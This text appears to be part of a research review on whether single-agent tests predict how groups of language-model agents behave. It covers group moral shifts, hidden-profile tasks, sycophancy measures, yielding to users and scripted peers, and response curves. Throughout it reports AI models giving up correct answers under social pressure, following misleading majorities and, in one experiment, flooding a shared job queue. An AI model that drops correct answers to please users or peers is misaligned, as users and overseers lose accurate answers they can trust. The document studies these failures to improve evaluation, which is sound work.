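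Solo answers can still help predict what groups do if groups depart from them in a consistent way. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found a consistent shift in moral judgments. Two or three copies of a model discussed a moral dilemma for six rounds and rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. For each of the six models, groups found the harm more acceptable than solo agents did in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The table, calculated from the published log odds, shows how much being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale.

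| Model | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 |

For GPT-4.1, the shift was clear only in groups of three. All six models shifted in the same direction, so a developer could reasonably expect a seventh to do the same, but the size of its shift would be hard to predict. Unlike the groups, solo agents did not have six rounds to reconsider their answers, so repetition could explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because groups showed no clear shift on impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves several.

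Human groups show a similar shift, but apparently for a different reason. An earlier study attributed the shift in people to greater concern for consequences, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues found that models showed either less concern for moral rules or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people. Data on human groups are therefore a poor substitute for testing groups of agents.

### When each agent knows something different

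Solo tests are especially uninformative when group members have different evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows a different strength of candidate B. Each agent alone sees three strengths for A and one for B, but if they pool what they know, B leads by four to three.

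Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of this kind on several of the company's Claude models. Groups of four discussed choices in hiring, investment and property, then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, but groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the shared facts misled these groups.

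All these models would have scored almost equally well in a solo test that supplied every fact. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) found the same kind of shortfall with GPT-4.1 and five other models. Groups of every model were less accurate than a single agent with complete information.

Anthropic also tested single agents with scripted peers. A listener made decisions, such as which of two routes to take, from the overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the listener could notice that one scout's reports contradicted the others. As that rate rose, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

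Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so some general ability may help with both. But the two tasks also require opposite behaviour. The listener has to discount one scout who disagrees with the rest, while a member of a hidden-profile group has to take seriously a fact that only one agent reports. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more sceptical would help with one task and hurt with the other. A test that rewards only resistance could therefore favour a model whose groups ignore the one agent with the decisive fact.

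### Why one sycophancy score is not enough

Developers often summarise how a model responds to a user's pressure as a single rate. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) examined what such a rate leaves out. Eight recent models, including Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, answered 200 questions with reasoning turned off. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer or opinion three times, in one of 13 styles, including plain repetition, appeals to authority and displays of despair. The researchers tested two of the models again at maximum reasoning, for a total of 103,939 graded replies.

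The table shows how often the eight models ended up endorsing the user's answer, excluding conversations in which the model had endorsed it from the start.

| Type of question | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Facts with a known answer | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
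| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues then measured how well three factors explained who yielded and when. They used McFadden's R², defined as

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a model that gives every conversation the same chance of yielding).

R², which is 0 when the factors explain nothing, was 0.523 with question type, language model and pressure style all included. Removing question type lowered it by 0.485, removing language model by 0.139 and removing pressure style by 0.009. These drops add up to more than 0.523 because removing a factor also removes its interactions with the others.

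These figures partly reflect the choice of questions. In a benchmark with only factual questions, the type of question would explain little. The choice of questions also makes an overall score hard to interpret. At the average rates in the table, a test with equal numbers of factual questions and personal choices would give a sycophancy score of 39 percent, while one with nine factual questions for every personal choice would give 9 percent for the same models.

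Models also rank differently on different types of question, which a single score does not show. On contested policies, Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4 percent of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4 percent. On unknowable quantities, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.5-397B never asserted the figure the user wanted, while Gemini-3-Flash did in 35.6 percent.

The results on harder puzzles are probably the most relevant to debates on problems with right answers. Models gave in on 3.5 percent of the puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5 percent of those they could not. At maximum reasoning, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna solved nearly all of the harder puzzles and never gave in. How often such models give in when they are in a group may therefore depend more on whether they can solve the group's problems than on a general readiness to agree.

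The timing of the pressure also matters. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images that they could answer correctly without interference. A user asserted a wrong answer either with the question or after the model had answered. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Pressure with the question | Pressure after the first answer |
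|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Gemini resisted pressure most in one version of the test, and Grok did in the other. Debaters usually answer before they read their peers' answers, so the right-hand column should be closer to their situation. A benchmark that puts the pressure in the opening question could lead a developer to pick the wrong model.

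In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) looked for a link between a single-turn score and yielding later in a conversation. Six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers after a neutral request to reconsider, and 15 to 34 percent after a user contradicted them. On average, the neutral request produced almost a third as many changes as the contradiction, so much of what looks like sycophancy may be inconsistency.

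Across six models, the tendency to call reviews genuine in the single-turn test correlated only weakly (−0.16) with how often a model later abandoned a right answer. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.75, so this result, like the one in *MAEBE*, does not rule out a relation.

The size of the harm is also unclear. Contradiction turned a right answer wrong in 19.4 percent of trials and a wrong answer right in 6.1 percent, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3 points from the single-turn baseline. Both figures can be correct only if the first answers in the contradiction test were about seven points more accurate than that baseline.

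### A user and a group on the same model

Kumarappan and Mujoo, who used the model's internal state as a proxy for its answer, also compared pressure from one user with pressure from several peers. On humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer confidently alone, the model yielded to one insistent user in 44.0 percent of cases and to three scripted peers in 75.75 percent. Repeating the user's claim until the message was as long as the peers' text raised the single-user rate only to 45.5 percent, so length doesn't explain the difference.

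The gap was smaller on science questions that require calculation, where Llama yielded to the user in 65.5 percent of cases and to peers in 74.5 percent. On college computer science the gap reversed, with rates of 78.1 percent for the user and 65.1 percent for peers. The reversal is uncertain because the user test had only 32 questions and the peer test 43, the peer test's questions were chosen by a looser standard, and the peers' arguments came from simple templates. But Llama clearly yielded to the user more often when it had to calculate an answer than when it had to recall one, while it yielded to peers about equally often on the humanities and the calculation questions.

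Using the wrong one of these rates can lead to large errors in a prediction about a group. Suppose five agents would all answer correctly alone, and each separately reads the same misleading text. If each yields with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three give the wrong answer is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table applies this formula to the four models that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested on the humanities questions.

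| Model | Yields to one user | Yields to three peers | Wrong majority predicted from the user rate | Wrong majority predicted from the peer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 75.8% | 39% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 87.2% | 77% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4% | 15.2% | 53% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A developer who relied on the user test would underestimate the danger for Llama and greatly overestimate it for Gemma, so no fixed adjustment would correct both predictions. The user test also ranks Gemma as more vulnerable than Llama, which is the reverse of the peer test's ranking.

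Recent models also distinguish between the people who challenge them. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave an agent the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. The agent estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as how much the client should set aside for customers who don't pay. Someone then told the agent its estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Wang tested twelve settings of models from four families.

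The agents revised their estimates under pressure from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer at another firm. In most settings, they did not revise them under pressure from the client's chief financial officer, who had an obvious interest in the result. When the challenge came with a career benefit, the agents revised less and described the offer as a threat to their independence. Some models moved only toward the more cautious estimate, and others moved in either direction.

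Wang had expected, from organisational theory, that the agents would defer to members of their own firm and resist all outsiders. They also deferred to the outside reviewer, which suggests that an apparent interest in the outcome mattered more than membership of the firm. The cases had no correct estimate, so the experiment measures how much the agents changed their estimates, not whether they were wrong. It still exposes a weakness of tests with a self-interested user, because a model that resists such a user may defer to a peer with no stake in the answer, which is how the other agents in a debate appear.

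### One yielding rate or a whole response curve

Tests with scripted peers come closest to what an agent meets in a group, but their results also depend on details of the setup. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 118 real submissions to a scientific conference. One agent read a submission with four scripted reviews and made a recommendation. A second agent read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's real decision, while the fourth was detailed and argued for it.

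The final decision followed the vague majority in 20 percent of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 71 percent for GLM-5.3, with the other models in between. These rates overstate the influence of the reviews, because agents that saw only the paper already decided against the conference in 31 percent of cases on average. Compared with each model's paper-only decisions, the reviews did not raise the rate for Claude Opus 5 and raised it by 47 percentage points for GLM-5.3. The paper-only condition serves the same purpose as a re-ask control in a debate.

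The rate also depended on the size of the majority, so a benchmark that reports the rate for only one size does not show what it would be for others. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, agents followed two vague reviews over one detailed review in 28 percent of cases, three over one in 53 percent, and four over one in 62 percent.

The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, so a test of the first agent alone would have predicted almost every final decision. Single-agent tests can therefore work for a simple chain, in which the agents never discuss the case. The high agreement also means that the second agent provided almost no independent check.

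To predict an exchange in which every agent can change its answer, a developer needs the model's response curve, which is how often it yields at each split of opinion among its peers. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured much of this curve for Llama by varying how many scripted peers argued for the wrong answer while the rest argued for the right one. The table shows how often Llama yielded when the same kind of text appeared in three different places in the prompt.

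| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | In the user's message | As the model's own earlier replies | As the output of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | under 13% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 12.8% | 60.3% | 76.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 16.5% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 75.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

These figures can give a rough forecast for a large population. Suppose 80 percent of the agents currently give a wrong answer, and each agent answers again after reading peers in that proportion. The new share of wrong answers is the curve's value at 80 percent. That share is about 17 percent when the peers' text appears in the user's message, so the wrong answer quickly loses support, but it is 87 percent when the text appears as a tool's output, so the wrong answer gains support.

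With tool output, Llama yielded in 44 percent of cases when 60 percent of the group was wrong and in 71 percent when 67 percent was wrong, so the tipping point lies somewhere between those two shares. A test with only three unanimous peers would have produced a high rate of yielding in both cases, but would not have shown that the two populations would move in opposite directions.

No one has checked this forecast against a live group. It also covers only questions that Llama can answer alone, and it assumes that live agents argue as well as the scripted ones. De Marzo and colleagues' curves did pass such a check, but their live agents had no memory and exchanged only opinions, so each agent read almost exactly the kind of prompt used to measure the curves.

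### What scripted peers leave out

A single-agent test with scripted peers measures how easily an agent gives way, but not how well it argues. Both affect how far a group moves, because agents in a live group write their own arguments. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the peers' persuasive arguments with deliberately weak ones, Llama's yielding rate fell from 75.8 to 30.3 percent, even though the same three peers still agreed on the same answer.

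A curve measured on a single reply also can't include the effects of the history that agents build up in a live group. Grok-4.2-Reasoning behaved very differently once its own first answer was in its context, and after several rounds an agent has a longer record of what it and its peers have written. In the naming games run by Ashery and colleagues, some preferences appeared only after the agents had such a history.

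If a group mixes several models, each model needs its own curve. If agents can also see which model each peer runs, a model may respond differently to different peers, so six models could require up to 36 curves. Average curves may not be an adequate substitute. In *MAEBE*, the largest departure from solo ratings occurred in the mixed groups.

Even accurate curves can mispredict a vote if the agents' errors are correlated, and copies of a model can behave very similarly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate branch of the code the same name. A developer can detect some of this correlation by testing one model repeatedly on each question and looking at which questions it gets wrong, instead of only averaging across questions.

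Feedback is the hardest thing to reproduce in a single-agent test, because each agent changes the situation that the others face. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a shared computer system with limited capacity. The agents checked the queue up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking often could be sensible for one agent, but it overwhelmed the system when every agent did it. Feedback also affects hidden-profile tasks. With a scripted peer, a test can show how an agent reacts when the peer reveals a decisive fact, but not whether a live peer would have mentioned it.

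### A test that would answer the question

None of the experiments described so far tests, across many models, whether those that yield more in single-agent tests also yield more in live groups. Zhang and Chen compared 15 models, but both of their measures came from single-agent tests. De Marzo and colleagues predicted the behaviour of live populations, but only for exchanges of bare opinions. Anthropic gave its models both a scripted test and a live one, but the tests used different tasks, and its report gives no correlation between the results.

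A direct test would need about 29 models to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Each model would first answer a set of questions alone, several times, so that lucky guesses average out. The experimenters would then measure how often it changes its answer when asked again, when a user pressures it, and after it reads scripted responses from peers in every possible split between right and wrong. The scripts should use arguments that the models wrote, in the same prompt format as the live discussion.

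The same models would then work in live groups on new questions of similar difficulty, and the experimenters would publish a prediction for each group beforehand. In the chest problem, agents 1 and 2 start with the correct answer, 595, and the other three start with 560. Suppose the scripted tests show that an agent with the right answer gives it up 30 percent of the time when one peer agrees and three disagree, and that an agent with the wrong answer corrects it 25 percent of the time when its peers are evenly split. If all five agents revise once, independently, the group has a correct majority in about 35 percent of runs. A live rate of 10 or 60 percent would mean that the scripted tests had left out something important.

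To find out what they had missed, the experimenters could add one feature of live discussion at a time:

| Live group | What it adds to the scripted test |
|---|---|
| Copies of one model exchange bare answers once | Real mistakes, which the copies may share |
| The copies also exchange reasons | Live argument |
| The exchange continues for several rounds | Memory and feedback |
| The group mixes different models | Different abilities and reactions to one another |

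If predictions from single-agent tests were accurate when agents shared only their answers but failed once agents gave reasons, a separate test of persuasiveness might correct them. If the predictions failed only after several rounds, the developer would need to measure how an agent's responses change as its history grows.

A correlation alone would not be enough to judge the result, because a scripted test could rank the models correctly and still underestimate every group's error rate by 30 percentage points. The experimenters should also report the average size of the prediction error and compare it with that of simpler forecasts, such as assuming that the opening majority always wins. They should set any adjustable part of the method on some models and check it on others.

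Noise in the tests also limits how high the correlation between them can be. If repeating the single-agent test gives scores that correlate at 0.8, and repeating the live test gives scores that correlate at 0.7, the expected correlation between the two tests can't exceed √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.7 would then mean that the single-agent test predicts live groups almost as well as is possible with this much noise.
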